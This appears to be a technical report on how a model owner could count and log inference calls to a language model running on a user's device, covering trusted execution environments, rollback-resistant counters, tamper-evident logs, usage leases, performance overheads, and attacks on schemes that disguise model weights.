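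Sarmenta and colleagues wanted to let a customer decrypt a limited number of media files, using a key that works only a set number of times. Encrypting a model's weights under such a key isn't enough, because a user who decrypts them once can run the model forever. The model's owner can instead put a signing key limited to 1,000 uses in the TPM, so that the TPM, instead of the owner, signs the enclave's fresh random number for each call. The enclave then has no counter to roll back, and any clones must share the same 1,000 signatures. Sarmenta and colleagues describe a similar exchange for digital cash, where each signature is worth a fixed amount.

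Android phones offer a version of this in their key store, which can limit how many times a key is used. According to Wu's *Add limited use keys related tag into KeyMint aidl*, when the hardware enforces the limit, the phone should invalidate a key with no uses left in secure storage such as the replay-protected block. A test in *Add more tests for limited use key feature*, from e Foundation's copy of Android source code, requires hardware enforcement for single-use keys on phones whose secure hardware supports rollback resistance.

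When the hardware can't limit how many times a key can be used, Android's software does, according to e Foundation's *Add more vts tests related to limited use key*. Code hosted by OmniROM shows that this software lowers a number in a database, and a user who controls the operating system could restore that number. A model owner who sells 1,000 calls would therefore do better to issue 1,000 single-use keys than one key with a limit of 1,000. The owner should also check that the hardware enforces the limit, which is possible because Android lists hardware-enforced conditions separately, according to Android Open Source Project documentation.

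Recent Apple devices contain a chip, the Secure Storage Component, whose protected counters limit passcode guesses. The chip resists rollback, but Apple reserves the counters for its own software, so a model's owner can't use them to meter calls.

### Counters on other machines

Matetic and colleagues' system, ROTE, keeps an enclave's counter on other computers. Before the enclave accepts a new state, it sends the new counter value to enclaves on several assisting machines and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it asks them for the latest value and compares this with its sealed file. The group needs

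n = f + 2u + 1

machines to tolerate f compromised ones and u that are unreachable or restarting. With one of each, n is 4. An update takes 1 to 2 ms on a local network, but hundreds of milliseconds or more when the machines are far apart.

The user can still roll everything back by resetting the whole group of machines at once. For example, if the assisting machines are all among the twenty workstations of the hospital being monitored, one administrator could reset them all. Some of the machines must therefore be outside the user's control. The owner's server could be one of them, but the enclave could no longer work offline if it had to update that server at every call. It can instead report to the server periodically, but calls made since the last report could then be rolled back unless a local counter protects them.

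### Checking that a later log extends an earlier one

When a report arrives, the owner needs to check that the user hasn't changed the entries already reported. With a chain of hashes, the owner must go through every entry since the last report. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) replaces the chain with a tree, which makes the check much shorter.

Suppose the log has three entries on Monday and seven on Friday. Let a₁ to a₇ be the hashes of the entries, and let H(x, y) be the hash of x and y joined together. The tree hashes neighbouring entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on up to a single top hash. Write b₁₂ for H(a₁, a₂), b₅₆ for H(a₅, a₆) and ∅ for an empty place. The two top hashes are

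Monday: H(H(b₁₂, H(a₃, ∅)), ∅)

Friday: H(H(b₁₂, H(a₃, a₄)), H(b₅₆, H(a₇, ∅))).

The owner has both top hashes but not the entries. The device sends him the values b₁₂, a₃, a₄, b₅₆ and a₇. He uses b₁₂ and a₃ to recompute Monday's hash, and all five to recompute Friday's. If both match, Friday's log begins with Monday's three entries. To cheat, the user would have to find different entries with the same hashes, which the hash function makes infeasible.

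The number of values grows only with the height of the tree. To prove that one event is in a log of 80 million, Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed 3 KB, where a hash chain might need 800 MB. At the same size per event, a chain for a device that makes 1,000 calls a day would need less than 4 MB a year, so size alone doesn't justify a tree for one user. A tree is more useful to an owner who checks a million devices, or to a user who wants to prove that their log is consistent without handing over all of it.

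Crosby and Wallach stress that tampering goes unnoticed if nobody audits the log. In their setting, many clients send events to one untrusted logger, and each client immediately passes the logger's signed top hash to an auditor. On a private device, the user is the only client and also controls the disk, so nobody else will notice if the user deletes an entry before reporting it.

### The log that never arrives

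If the user keeps his device offline, the enclave can only stop answering until he connects it. The model's owner can enforce this with a lease, a permission to make N calls within a time T. To renew the lease, the enclave sends a fresh random number and its log, or just the count and the top hash. The owner checks that the log extends the previous one and signs a renewal that includes the random number, so the user can't reuse an old renewal.

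If the device can make at most r calls per day, the largest number of calls that can go unreported under one lease is

U = min(N, rT).

A language model that takes 50 seconds per response can make 1,728 calls a day. With a seven-day lease and no limit on calls, a user could therefore hide 12,096 calls. With a limit of 1,000 calls, the enclave stops after about 14 hours of continuous use.

The owner can't make N very small, because honest users need enough calls to last until they reconnect. A user who makes d calls a day and may be offline for D days needs a lease of at least d × D calls. For someone who makes 50 calls a day, the trade-off looks like this:

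| Longest time offline | Calls the lease must allow | Time to use them up without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 42 minutes |
| 1 week | 350 | 4.9 hours |
| 30 days | 1,500 | 20.8 hours |

A lease that covers a month of normal offline use also lets a malicious user make 1,500 unreported calls in less than a day, then destroy the device or never reconnect it.

For billing, the owner can charge for the whole lease in advance, so a missing log costs him nothing. For safety, he has to accept that he may never see the contents of up to N calls per lease. Across 10,000 devices, each with a lease of 1,000 calls, that could be 10 million. He must also tie each lease to an identified customer. An SGX report doesn't identify the chip, so an anonymous user could withhold one log, set up a new enclave and start again.

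The limit on calls requires only a counter, but the time limit requires a clock that the user can't set back. Without a time limit, a user could make 900 of his 1,000 calls in one night and withhold the log for a year. The owner would know from his own clock that the report was late and could refuse to renew the lease, but he couldn't stop the remaining 100 calls.

Trusted clocks are scarce on user devices. Android Developers' *Android Keystore system* states that secure hardware usually doesn't enforce dates on keys because it normally has no independent, secure real-time clock. Hartono and colleagues assume a trusted source of time. They suggest that an enclave could fetch the time from a trusted server and then track it locally. On newer versions of SGX, the enclave could do this with the processor's tick counter, but only until it is interrupted. It would then need the server again, which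 an offline device can't reach.

The owner could require a connection after every restart, but this would lock out a traveller whose laptop restarts offline. The owner could also limit the hours the enclave runs instead of the days that pass. A switched-off device makes no calls, so this limit still caps the number of unreported calls, but the user can withhold the log for as long as the device stays off.

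## Which user devices have the hardware, and how much slower does the model run?

Counting calls inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) works only if the user's device can run the whole model there. The TEE must accept a program from the model's owner, who usually didn't make the device, and have room for several gigabytes of weights. Programs in the TEE should also be able to use the accelerator, meaning the graphics processor (GPU) or the neural processing unit (NPU), because the main processor alone can take ten times as long to work through a prompt.

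As of October 2026, no mainstream phone, laptop or home computer appears to meet all three requirements for an outside company. Researchers have largely solved the memory and accelerator problems on phone-class chips, with a modest slowdown. They haven't solved the third problem, getting permission to load code into the TEE, because device makers decide who gets it.

### TrustZone belongs to the phone maker

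TrustZone, the TEE on most phones, has hardware that could protect a large model. But *CAEC* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2025) describes TrustZone's secure world as "usually reserved for vendor specific services" and closed to third-party code. Typical uses are checking fingerprints and preventing people from copying films. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a system that runs language models in TrustZone. The device vendor signs the inference program with its private key, and the secure world's operating system checks the signature whenever the program starts.

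A model's owner who wants TrustZone to log calls therefore needs every phone maker to sign the logging program, and to sign it again after each update. A company that makes both the phone and the model can sign the program itself. A small developer would have to persuade the makers to accept a risk, because the secure world can read all of the phone's memory, so a bug in the developer's program could expose much more than that program's own data. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues, 2025) attributes the makers' restrictions to this high level of privilege. Secure-world programs often can't use the GPU, and OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the secure world, gives them only 32 MB of memory.

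TrustZone hardware can protect only about eight regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken block. Finding a large unbroken block on a running phone is slow, so makers normally reserve the regions when the phone starts. If a phone reserved 8 GB this way for a language model, other apps couldn't use that memory even when nobody was using the model.

### Arm's replacement is not on sale

Arm announced its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) in 2021. It lets a device create virtual machines, called realms, whose memory the device's operating system can't read. The hardware tags each 4 KB page of memory with the part of the system that owns it, and checks the tag whenever a program tries to use the page. A realm can therefore take any free pages, wherever they are, and can grow as long as the device has memory left.

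Arm intended realms to run outside companies' code. In the design of Abdollahi and colleagues, the device downloads a public realm image, and the model's owner sends the realm the weights after remote attestation, as in *MLCapsule*. They suggest that the image could also set usage limits, such as an expiry date or a maximum number of inferences, and shut the realm down when a limit is reached. They don't say where the realm would store its inference count, which would need rollback protection like any other count.

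CCA's design meets the demands for outside code and for memory, but *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that no CCA hardware was commercially available, and *RealmEye* (2026) reported the same in August. The first version of CCA also lacks accelerator support. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that a realm's isolation covers only the main processor, not the memory of a separate GPU. Arm plans an extension that would let a realm take control of a GPU or an NPU.

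Android's virtualisation framework can already run a protected virtual machine, which is similar to a realm and can't be read by the Android kernel. The machine uses ordinary memory, so a model of several gigabytes can fit if the phone has the space. But *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi et al.) points out that the protection comes from Android's hypervisor, the program that manages virtual machines, and not from dedicated hardware. The model's owner has to trust that the user hasn't replaced or broken into the hypervisor. Android has also generally let only preinstalled apps create these machines, so an outside developer again needs the phone maker's help.

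### Apple devices and personal computers

Apple's Secure Enclave is a small, separate processor that runs Apple's software. Apps can use it to create a cryptographic key and sign data with that key, but they can't load a program into the enclave. The enclave could therefore sign a log of inferences but couldn't guarantee that the log was complete, because the model would still run on the main processor, in memory that a user who controlled the operating system could read.

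Personal computers used to offer more, because Intel's SGX accepted programs from outside companies. Intel has since deprecated SGX on end-user devices, as Abdollahi and colleagues note, though it still sells server processors with SGX. Older desktops and laptops still have it, but their enclaves are far too small for a language model. SGX's successors, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, isolate whole virtual machines and have plenty of memory. Cloud providers have adopted both, but home computers generally lack them.

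Windows 11 has enclaves that don't need SGX. The Windows hypervisor hides part of an ordinary program from the rest of the system, including the kernel, so the protection depends on the hypervisor, as it does on Android. Outside developers can write such enclaves if they have a signing certificate that Microsoft accepts. The enclave's code runs on the main processor and can't use the graphics card, so a large model would run slowly even if it fit.

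Some graphics cards have their own confidential mode. In this mode, the card encrypts its traffic with the main processor, keeps other software out of its memory and can attest to its state. Nvidia introduced the mode with the H100, a data-centre card of its Hopper generation, and kept it in the later Blackwell generation. None of its GeForce cards, which are made for home computers, is known to have it.

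| Technology | Where it is | Outside company's code | Several gigabytes | Accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustZone | Most phones | Only if the phone maker signs it | In prototypes only | In prototypes only |
| Arm CCA | Not on sale | Yes | Yes | Planned |
| Android protected virtual machines | Some Android phones | Mostly preinstalled apps | Yes, if memory allows | Not normally |
| Secure Enclave | Apple devices | No | No | No |
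| Intel SGX | Older PCs, servers | Yes | Not on PCs | No |
| Windows enclaves | Windows 11 PCs | Yes, with an accepted certificate | Unproven | No |
| Confidential GPU mode | Data-centre cards | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A language model in TrustZone

If a phone maker agreed to sign the program, the slowdown could be small. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran language models in TrustZone on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a development board with 16 GB of memory and a small NPU. They tested four models, from TinyLlama (1.1 billion weights) to Llama-3-8B (8 billion), which took up 1.0 to 7.9 GB at one byte per weight.

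The researchers first measured performance without any special design. They gave Llama-3-8B a prompt of 512 tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Getting the model ready took 11.6 seconds, including up to 4.2 seconds to clear an unbroken block of memory, 2.3 to start the software and 0.9 to decrypt the weights. Reading the weights from storage accounts for most of the rest. The main processor then needed 164 seconds to work through the prompt, so the user would have waited almost three minutes for the first word.

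TZ-LLM shortens the preparation by doing it while the model is running. A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, layer by layer. While the first layers process the prompt, the system sets aside memory for the later ones, reads them from storage and decrypts them. After the response, it frees memory starting with the last layers, so the remaining memory stays in one block and the next call can start at once with the layers still loaded. A drawback is that the system loads weights that a call doesn't need. It loads every part of a mixture-of-experts model, even though such a model uses only some of its parts for each token.

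The NPU was the harder problem, because other apps need it too. Its ordinary driver has about 60,000 lines of code, which would bring many potential bugs into the secure world. Switching the NPU between two complete drivers would also take 32 milliseconds each time. The researchers instead left scheduling and power management with the ordinary operating system and put a driver of about 1,000 lines in the secure world to start the protected jobs. Before each protected job, this driver locks the operating system out of the NPU, waits for any unprotected job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read protected memory. If it allowed access earlier, an unprotected job still running could copy the weights.

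Wang and colleagues compared TZ-LLM with an unprotected program that also loads its weights from storage for each call. Across three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM took 5.2 to 28.3 per cent longer to produce the first token and then generated text 1.3 to 4.9 per cent more slowly. The wait for the first token grew most with medium-length prompts, by 22 to 55 per cent at 128 tokens. With short prompts, reading from storage is slow enough that TZ-LLM can do its extra work in the meantime. With long prompts, it can do that work while the NPU is computing. With medium-length prompts, memory allocation and decryption compete with the model for the main processor.

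The slowdown is larger when compared with an unprotected program that keeps all its weights in memory. Wang and colleagues report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times for short dialogue prompts and 8 to 21 per cent for their longer prompts. They consider keeping every weight in memory impractical on a phone. That view is reasonable for an assistant that someone uses twice a day, but less so for one that answers all day.

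TZ-LLM also avoids the repeated decryption that slowed *MLCapsule*, because it decrypts the weights at most once per call. But it relies on changes to the secure world's operating system. The changes come to only about a hundred lines, and the test board allowed them, but on a retail phone only the manufacturer could make them.

### Two ways to find the memory

FlexServe, by Wu and colleagues, also prepares later layers while earlier ones run, but it secures memory differently. A small monitor beneath the ordinary operating system controls the tables that translate memory addresses, and it makes a page secure by removing it from the operating system's table. The pages don't have to be next to each other, so the system doesn't need to clear a block. On a similar board, with half of its 16 GB already in use, setting aside 8 GB took 0.57 seconds instead of 6.44.

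Wang and colleagues had considered and rejected this method. In their tests, the extra translation tables slowed other apps by 2.0 per cent on average and up to 9.8 per cent while the protection was on. TZ-LLM's method slowed other apps by up to 6.7 per cent, but only while the model was processing a prompt. Wang and colleagues also objected that the tables don't stop other devices in the phone from reading memory directly. FlexServe addresses both problems. Its monitor removes protected pages from the tables that those devices use, and it switches the protection off when nobody has used the model for a while. Switching it back on takes about 3 milliseconds.

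Both groups found that keeping weights in memory causes problems for other programs on the device. Wu and colleagues measured a OnePlus 12, a phone with 16 GB of memory, and found 8.83 GB in use right after it started. Another 8 GB for a language model would exceed the total, although a phone can clear some of what is in use. On their board, keeping 8 GB allocated to the secure world slowed a database running beside it from 1,546 transactions a second to 883. Returning the memory after every call made the wait for the first token about two and a half times as long. FlexServe lets the ordinary operating system request pages back when memory runs short, and the secure world selects which weights to drop.

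FlexServe records how often each model runs and how long the prompts are, and uses this record only to manage memory. The record is already a crude usage log inside the secure world, and the program that writes it could also sign it and send it to the model's owner.

### CCA figures come from substitutes

The often-quoted overhead of CCA is 17 to 22 per cent. Abdollahi and colleagues obtained this figure on Arm's Fixed Virtual Platform, which simulates a CCA processor. They ran eight models, the largest 1.2 GB, in a realm and in an ordinary virtual machine, 25 times each, and counted the instructions that the simulated processor executed. TinyLlama needed 97.4 billion instructions per call in the realm and 81.9 billion outside it. Passing data in and out of the realm had a higher overhead, up to 133 per cent, but was a tiny part of the total.

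The simulator counts instructions but doesn't reproduce how a real chip caches data or waits for memory, so the count doesn't measure running time. The researchers warn that real hardware may not show the same overhead. The comparison also leaves out accelerators, which a realm can't yet use.

*AgenTEE* measured time on a real board with an ordinary Arm chip, which doesn't have CCA, so modified firmware imitated it. Llama-3.2-1B, compressed to 773 MB, took 289.6 seconds to answer a typical chatbot query in a realm, 284.9 seconds in an ordinary virtual machine and 277.8 seconds as an ordinary program. The realm was only 1.6 per cent slower than the virtual machine, which the simulator study also used as its baseline.

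These two results are compatible. A processor generating text spends time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, and extra instructions may fit into that time. The imitation could also miss costs that real CCA hardware will have. Until a chip is on sale, the evidence supports only a range of a few per cent to about 20 per cent. Using a slow board without an accelerator matters far more than the realm, since a very small model took almost five minutes to produce one answer.

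### The data-centre comparison

Servers have none of these gaps. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama-3-8B on a single H100 with and without confidential mode.

| | Requests at once | Confidential | Ordinary | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for first token | 1 | 71 ms | 65 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for first token | 64 | 79 ms | 68 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 99 | 117 | 15% fewer |
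| Tokens per second | 64 | 943 | 971 | 3% fewer |

Cai and colleagues emphasise the 3 per cent slowdown because a provider serves many customers at once. A personal device usually serves one, so the 15 per cent is a better guide to how much a confidential mode might slow a home graphics card. At that rate, the model would still write 99 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads.

### One call, cost by cost

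The table uses FlexServe's measurements to show where the time goes in a single call to Llama 3.1 8B at one byte per weight, about the largest model that a 16 GB phone could run. The prompt is 128 tokens long, and the weights start out in storage. The table adds 20 milliseconds to the measured times for a log entry, which is how long a counter update takes in a phone's replay-protected storage. Hashing a short prompt and signing the entry should add little to that.

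| Step | Unprotected | Plain TrustZone | FlexServe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set aside 8 GB of memory | 0.56 s | 6.44 s | 0.57 s |
| Read the weights from storage | 3.27 s | 3.27 s | 3.27 s |
| Decrypt the weights | none | 1.32 s | 1.32 s |
| Work through the prompt | 2.83 s | 30.06 s | 2.83 s |
| Switch the NPU to secure mode | none | none | 0.0002 s |
| Write the log entry | none | 0.02 s | 0.02 s |
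| Total, one step after another | 6.66 s | 41.11 s | 8.01 s |

The paper also gives 1.94 seconds for the unprotected NPU to process a prompt of this length, and doesn't explain why this differs from the 2.83 seconds. With the lower figure, the unprotected total would be 5.77 seconds.

In plain TrustZone, the largest delay comes from losing the NPU, which adds 27 seconds. Clearing an unbroken block of memory adds another 6. FlexServe removes almost all of both delays. The largest remaining delay from protection is decryption, which takes 1.32 seconds, or about a sixth of the total time. Some phones have hardware that decrypts data as it is read from storage, which could reduce this delay, but the test board didn't.

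The longest step in FlexServe's column is reading the weights, which an unprotected program also has to do. FlexServe overlaps the steps, so the wait is closer to the longest step than to the total. But decrypting while the model runs slows prompt processing from 2.83 to 3.33 seconds, so the wait can't fall much below that. At the same rates, a 3.3 GB model, such as the 3-billion-weight Qwen model that Wang and colleagues tested, would take only 1.35 seconds to read and 0.54 to decrypt. It would also leave the phone with enough memory for other apps.

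When generating a response, FlexServe was 3 per cent slower than the unprotected program on average, and about 6 per cent slower at worst. If the phone generates five tokens a second, a 200-token response takes 40 seconds, and the average slowdown adds 1.2 seconds. Part of the slowdown comes from switching the NPU between the secure world and other apps. Each switch takes a fraction of a millisecond, but a response needs many. In TZ-LLM, switching took up 2.3 to 5.7 per cent of the generation time.

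Once the model runs in the TEE, the log entry adds 0.02 seconds to a call that lasts well over 40 seconds, an increase of less than 0.05%. If the weights are still in memory from an earlier call, the phone doesn't have to read and decrypt them again, but the model then occupies half of the phone's memory between calls. Memory use is therefore the most serious drawback of protecting a language model on a phone, and even a model that answers in under ten seconds after a cold start may be too large to keep in memory.

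### Why "near-term" in the cloud doesn't mean near-term at home

Ansari rates TEE-attested inference as "near-term", which on his four-point scale means the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling. He bases the rating mainly on what large cloud companies sell. Google, for example, offers confidential virtual machines, and Nvidia's confidential mode covers the H100 and the newer B200. None of the four providers he examined offers attested inference through its model API, which he attributes to product decisions rather than missing technology.

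Cloud providers can already buy confidential graphics cards, but no GeForce card on sale has a confidential mode, and phone makers can't yet buy a chip with CCA. Phones do have a TEE, but the model's owner can't use it. Only the phone maker could change that, and it has no obvious reason to help another company charge for its model.

Attestation also serves a different purpose in the cloud. It lets a customer or regulator check that the provider, whose machines are in a guarded building, ran the model it promised. The provider can count calls without a TEE, and Ansari rates that kind of per-request accounting as deployable today. On a private device, the count depends on the TEE, which has to resist tampering by the person who holds the machine. Even for the commercial services Ansari rates, TEE attestation holds up fully in only two of the twelve combinations of attacker role and skill he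 considers, and partly in six.

The mechanism in his taxonomy most like a signed log entry is a hardware-backed certificate for each model output. He rates it lower, as "requires R&D", which means five to ten years, and found no provider that offers it. The rating may be too pessimistic for a log on a user's device, because an enclave that already runs the model can sign an entry with its own key in milliseconds, though getting that enclave onto the device is harder.

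## Can most of the model run on an unprotected graphics processor?

A trusted execution environment (TEE) with little memory and no accelerator can still take part in every call to the model. A shielded partition keeps a small part of the model in the TEE and runs the rest on the device's ordinary graphics processor (GPU), where the user can read everything that runs there. If the GPU's results are useless without the part in the TEE, every call still has to go through the TEE and be counted.

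When the whole model runs in the TEE, the user has no weights to run elsewhere. When the model is split between the TEE and an unprotected graphics processor, the user has most of the weights and lacks only some steps of the computation. The log then stays complete only as long as the user can't work out the missing steps.

Splitting the model still requires the device maker's permission to run code in the TEE, and there is little reason to do it where the TEE can use the accelerator, as it can in FlexServe. It makes most sense on devices whose TEE accepts outside code but is too small for the model, such as older PCs with SGX.

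*SoK* (2026), a survey of security for AI on mobile devices, distinguishes running the whole model in a TEE from two ways of partitioning it. In a partitioned design, the TEE either runs only the sensitive parts of the model or reconstructs correct results from a disguised model that runs outside the TEE.

### Keeping some layers in the TEE

The simplest partition puts some of the model's layers in the TEE and the rest outside it. DarkneTZ, a system from 2020, protects the last layers, which turn an image classifier's intermediate results into a label. The user can't get a label without these layers, so a counter in the TEE would record every call, but the user can still copy all the other layers.

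Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *TensorShield* why protecting only some layers isn't enough. A user can copy the unprotected layers, replace the protected ones with layers from a public model of the same design, and train the result on a few answers from the protected model. The copied layers give him a head start over someone who has only the answers. TensorShield instead estimates which weights would help such a copy most and protects those, wherever they are in the model. It protects enough of them that a simulated thief does at most about one percentage point better than he would with the whole model in the TEE. Compared with systems that protect only some layers, this lowered the accuracy of stolen models by 29 per cent on average. The evidence comes from simulated thefts, so a better attack could still succeed.

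TEESlice starts from a public model and adds small private slices to it. The slices run in the TEE and the public part runs on the GPU, so the user can read only the public weights. The slices need their own training, which changes the model's accuracy. *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several schemes on a set of small photographs and found that TEESlice lowered one classifier's accuracy from 95.3 to 93.5 per cent and raised another's from 82.2 to 84.7.

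The user can run the public part of a TEESlice model without any log, so the counter covers only inferences that use the private slices. That may suit a company that has adapted an open model to medical records, for example, but a developer who trained a language model from scratch has no public model to build on.

### Disguising the weights

Other partitions disguise all the large weight matrices before putting them on the GPU, and the TEE undoes the effect of the disguise on each result. Suppose the input is x = (2, 1) and the weight matrix W has rows (3, 1) and (1, 4). The correct result is xW = (7, 6).

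To disguise W by scaling and permutation, the enclave multiplies the first column by 2 and the second by 5, then swaps them. The GPU receives a matrix with rows (5, 6) and (20, 2) and returns (30, 14). The enclave swaps the two numbers back and divides them by 2 and 5 to get (7, 6). For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the enclave performs 4,096 divisions while the GPU performs almost 17 million multiplications.

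The enclave can also add a mask R to the weights. The GPU then returns xW + xR, and the enclave subtracts xR. If the entries of R are all independent random numbers, R hides W well, but computing xR takes as long as computing xW, so using the GPU saves the enclave no work. Practical schemes therefore use a mask with a simple structure. For example, the enclave can choose a vector v = (1, 2) and add 3v to the first column of W and v to the second. The GPU receives the rows (6, 2) and (7, 6) and returns (19, 10). The enclave needs to compute only one product, x · v = 4. It subtracts 3 × 4 from the first number and 4 from the second, and again gets (7, 6).

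These schemes descend from Slalom, a 2019 system that was designed instead to hide a customer's data from a cloud provider. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes how Slalom adds a random mask to the input, lets the GPU multiply, and subtracts a correction that the enclave prepared in advance. Slalom leaves the weights readable, as *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out, so by itself it can't force calls through a counter.

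Later schemes hide the weights in different ways:

- *ShadowNet* (2020) transforms the filters of image models and restores the results in the TEE. It also masks the data that passes between layers.
- TransLinkGuard, from 2024, reorders the weights of each layer differently. The TEE has to rearrange one layer's output before the next layer can use it.
- GroupCover, also from 2024, mixes groups of weight vectors, so that each vector on the GPU is a combination of several original ones.
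- NNSplitter changes only about 0.002 per cent of the weights and keeps the original values in the TEE. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, warn that a user who finds the changed weights can rebuild a nearly perfect copy.
- ArrowCloak, from 2025, combines scaling, permutation and a mask like the one above, in which every column receives a multiple of the same vector.

In all of these, a user who skips the enclave gets nonsense output, which is enough to stop someone who merely loads the disguised file into ordinary software.

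To keep the log accurate, the enclave must also check that the GPU processed the logged input. Otherwise the user could log a harmless prompt and have the GPU process another. Slalom already used Freivalds' algorithm for this check, which takes little computation. The enclave chooses a secret random vector r and computes Wr in advance. When the GPU returns a result Y for the input X, the enclave compares Yr with X(Wr). The two are equal if Y = XW and almost certainly differ otherwise.

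A partition also requires many exchanges with the TEE per call. If the TEE restores the results of every layer, a language model with 28 layers needs at least 28 exchanges per token, or 5,600 for a 200-token response. The TEE has to tie all of these exchanges to one log entry, or the user could continue a logged call with a different prompt.

### Amulet's two exchanges

Amulet, the system that Mao and colleagues published in December 2025, reduces this to two exchanges per pass through the model. It multiplies the weights of each layer by secret random matrices on both sides. For layer i, the GPU receives

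W̃ᵢ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢ Qᵢ.

If the layer's input arrives in the form xQᵢ₋₁, the GPU computes xQᵢ₋₁ · Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹WᵢQᵢ = xWᵢQᵢ. The two inner matrices cancel, and the result is in the form that the next layer needs. The enclave disguises the input at the start and restores the answer at the end. In between, the GPU also handles the steps that aren't matrix multiplications, which other schemes usually leave to the TEE. The counter can go at the end, where the enclave can record the call before it restores the answer.

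Mao and colleagues tested Amulet on a laptop with SGX and an Nvidia RTX 2070 Super, using twelve models ranging from small image classifiers to the largest GPT-2. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on the unprotected GPU, but was 8 to 9 times faster than running the whole model in the enclave and 1.5 to 3 times faster than earlier partitions. Amulet didn't change the labels the models assigned.

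These times leave out the preparation. The enclave took 4.5 seconds to disguise the smallest GPT-2 initially, and it also needs new masks for every inference, which took 0.72 seconds to prepare. The enclave can prepare masks while the device is idle, but a language model that writes text makes one pass per token. If each pass needs its own masks, a 200-token response takes about 145 seconds of preparation. Mao and colleagues used GPT-2 only to classify sentences, so their measurements don't cover text generation. Disguising a model also makes it larger. ResNet-50, an image classifier, grew from 90 to 266 MB.

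Amulet makes the strongest security claim of any scheme here. It states that the disguised weights contain no information about the original ones, so a user learns only what he could learn from the model's answers. The proof assumes that the random matrices are equally likely to turn W into any other matrix, but Amulet draws their entries from between −1 and 1, which doesn't achieve this, so the proof doesn't establish perfect secrecy for the scheme as built. In a layer with a single weight w, the GPU would receive w · q₁/q₀. A larger w makes a larger result more likely, so the result reveals something about w. This small leak doesn't by itself give anyone a working copy of the model, and neither of the 2026 analyses described below tested Amulet.

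### The shared direction in ArrowCloak

*Game of Arrows*, a 2025 paper, introduced ArrowCloak in response to an attack on earlier disguises. It showed that scaling and permutation leave the direction of each weight column intact. In the example above, scaling turned the column (3, 1) into (6, 2), which is twice as long but points the same way. Many models on user devices are fine-tuned versions of public models, and fine-tuning changes the columns only slightly, so a user can match the disguised columns to the public ones by direction. ArrowCloak prevents direct matching by adding a multiple of a secret vector to every column, which changes each column's direction.

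*Game of Arrows* claimed that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors, a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, found that the argument goes in the wrong direction, because a proof would have to show that anyone who breaks ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. *Game of Arrows* only rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to resemble that problem, and the rounding and probability distributions still differ from those in Learning with Errors. The paper introducing MOSAIC, a separate masking scheme from July 2026, made a similar criticism.

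The scheme's proof failed, and the scheme was also easy to break. Its mask has rank one, meaning that it adds a multiple of the same vector to every column, so that vector's direction stands out across the whole matrix. Liu and colleagues could estimate the direction to within 0.032 degrees and remove it, after which the columns again resembled those of the public model.

They tested six combinations of model and task: three classifiers, a model that outlines growths in medical images, and two versions of an image generator. They recovered the correct order of at least 99.92 per cent of the columns in every case. The rebuilt classifiers matched the originals' answers on 94.4 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs, and their accuracy differed from the originals' by at most 1.6 percentage points. Images from the rebuilt generator kept the main subject but differed in detail.

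The attack on BERT, a small language model, took 11.5 seconds. It needed only the disguised weights and the public model, not any outputs from the protected model.

A natural fix is to mask the columns with combinations of many secret vectors instead of multiples of a single vector. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT using a task with two possible answers, so a copy that answers at random should agree with the original about half the time.

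| Secret vectors in the mask | Agreement between copy and original | Work left in the TEE, compared with running all the protected multiplications there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.1% | 100% |

The repair makes the mask safe only once the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without the GPU, which removes the reason for having a partition. This comparison uses the operation counts in the last column, not running time.

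### Seven schemes, four operations

A second analysis, from September 2026, reached beyond ArrowCloak. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) showed that the weight disguises of seven published schemes, including TransLinkGuard, NNSplitter and ArrowCloak, use only four operations. They add a sparse mask S, which changes a few entries, add a low-rank mask L built from a few vectors, scale the columns (D), or reorder them (Π). However often a designer combines these operations, the result has the form

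(W + S + L) D Π.

An attack on this general form therefore threatens every combination. The weakness is again the direction of the columns. Scaling and reordering preserve it, a sparse mask barely changes it, and a low-rank mask changes it in only a few of hundreds of dimensions.

Zhou and colleagues tested five of the published disguises and the general form on four models, the largest with 1.5 billion weights. The attacker had the public model, several disguised versions of the protected model, and the protected model's answers for up to 1 per cent of the original training data. The attacker's copies reached an average accuracy of about 90 per cent. They would have reached 91 per cent if the weights had been unprotected, and 62.5 per cent if the attacker had had only the public model and the answers. The table gives four of the ten combinations of model and task.

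| Model and task | Weights in the open | Copy from the general form | Public model and answers only | Copy from the new disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, photographs | 90.4% | 90.6% | 68.4% | 53.4% |
| BERT-Base, logical inference | 84.7% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, film reviews | 94.1% | 92.4% | 51.2% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, logical inference | 91.4% | 89.3% | 72.4% | 74.7% |

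Many schemes change the disguise regularly so that an attacker can't study one version for long. In this attack, the changes help the attacker, who can compare the versions and see what stays the same.

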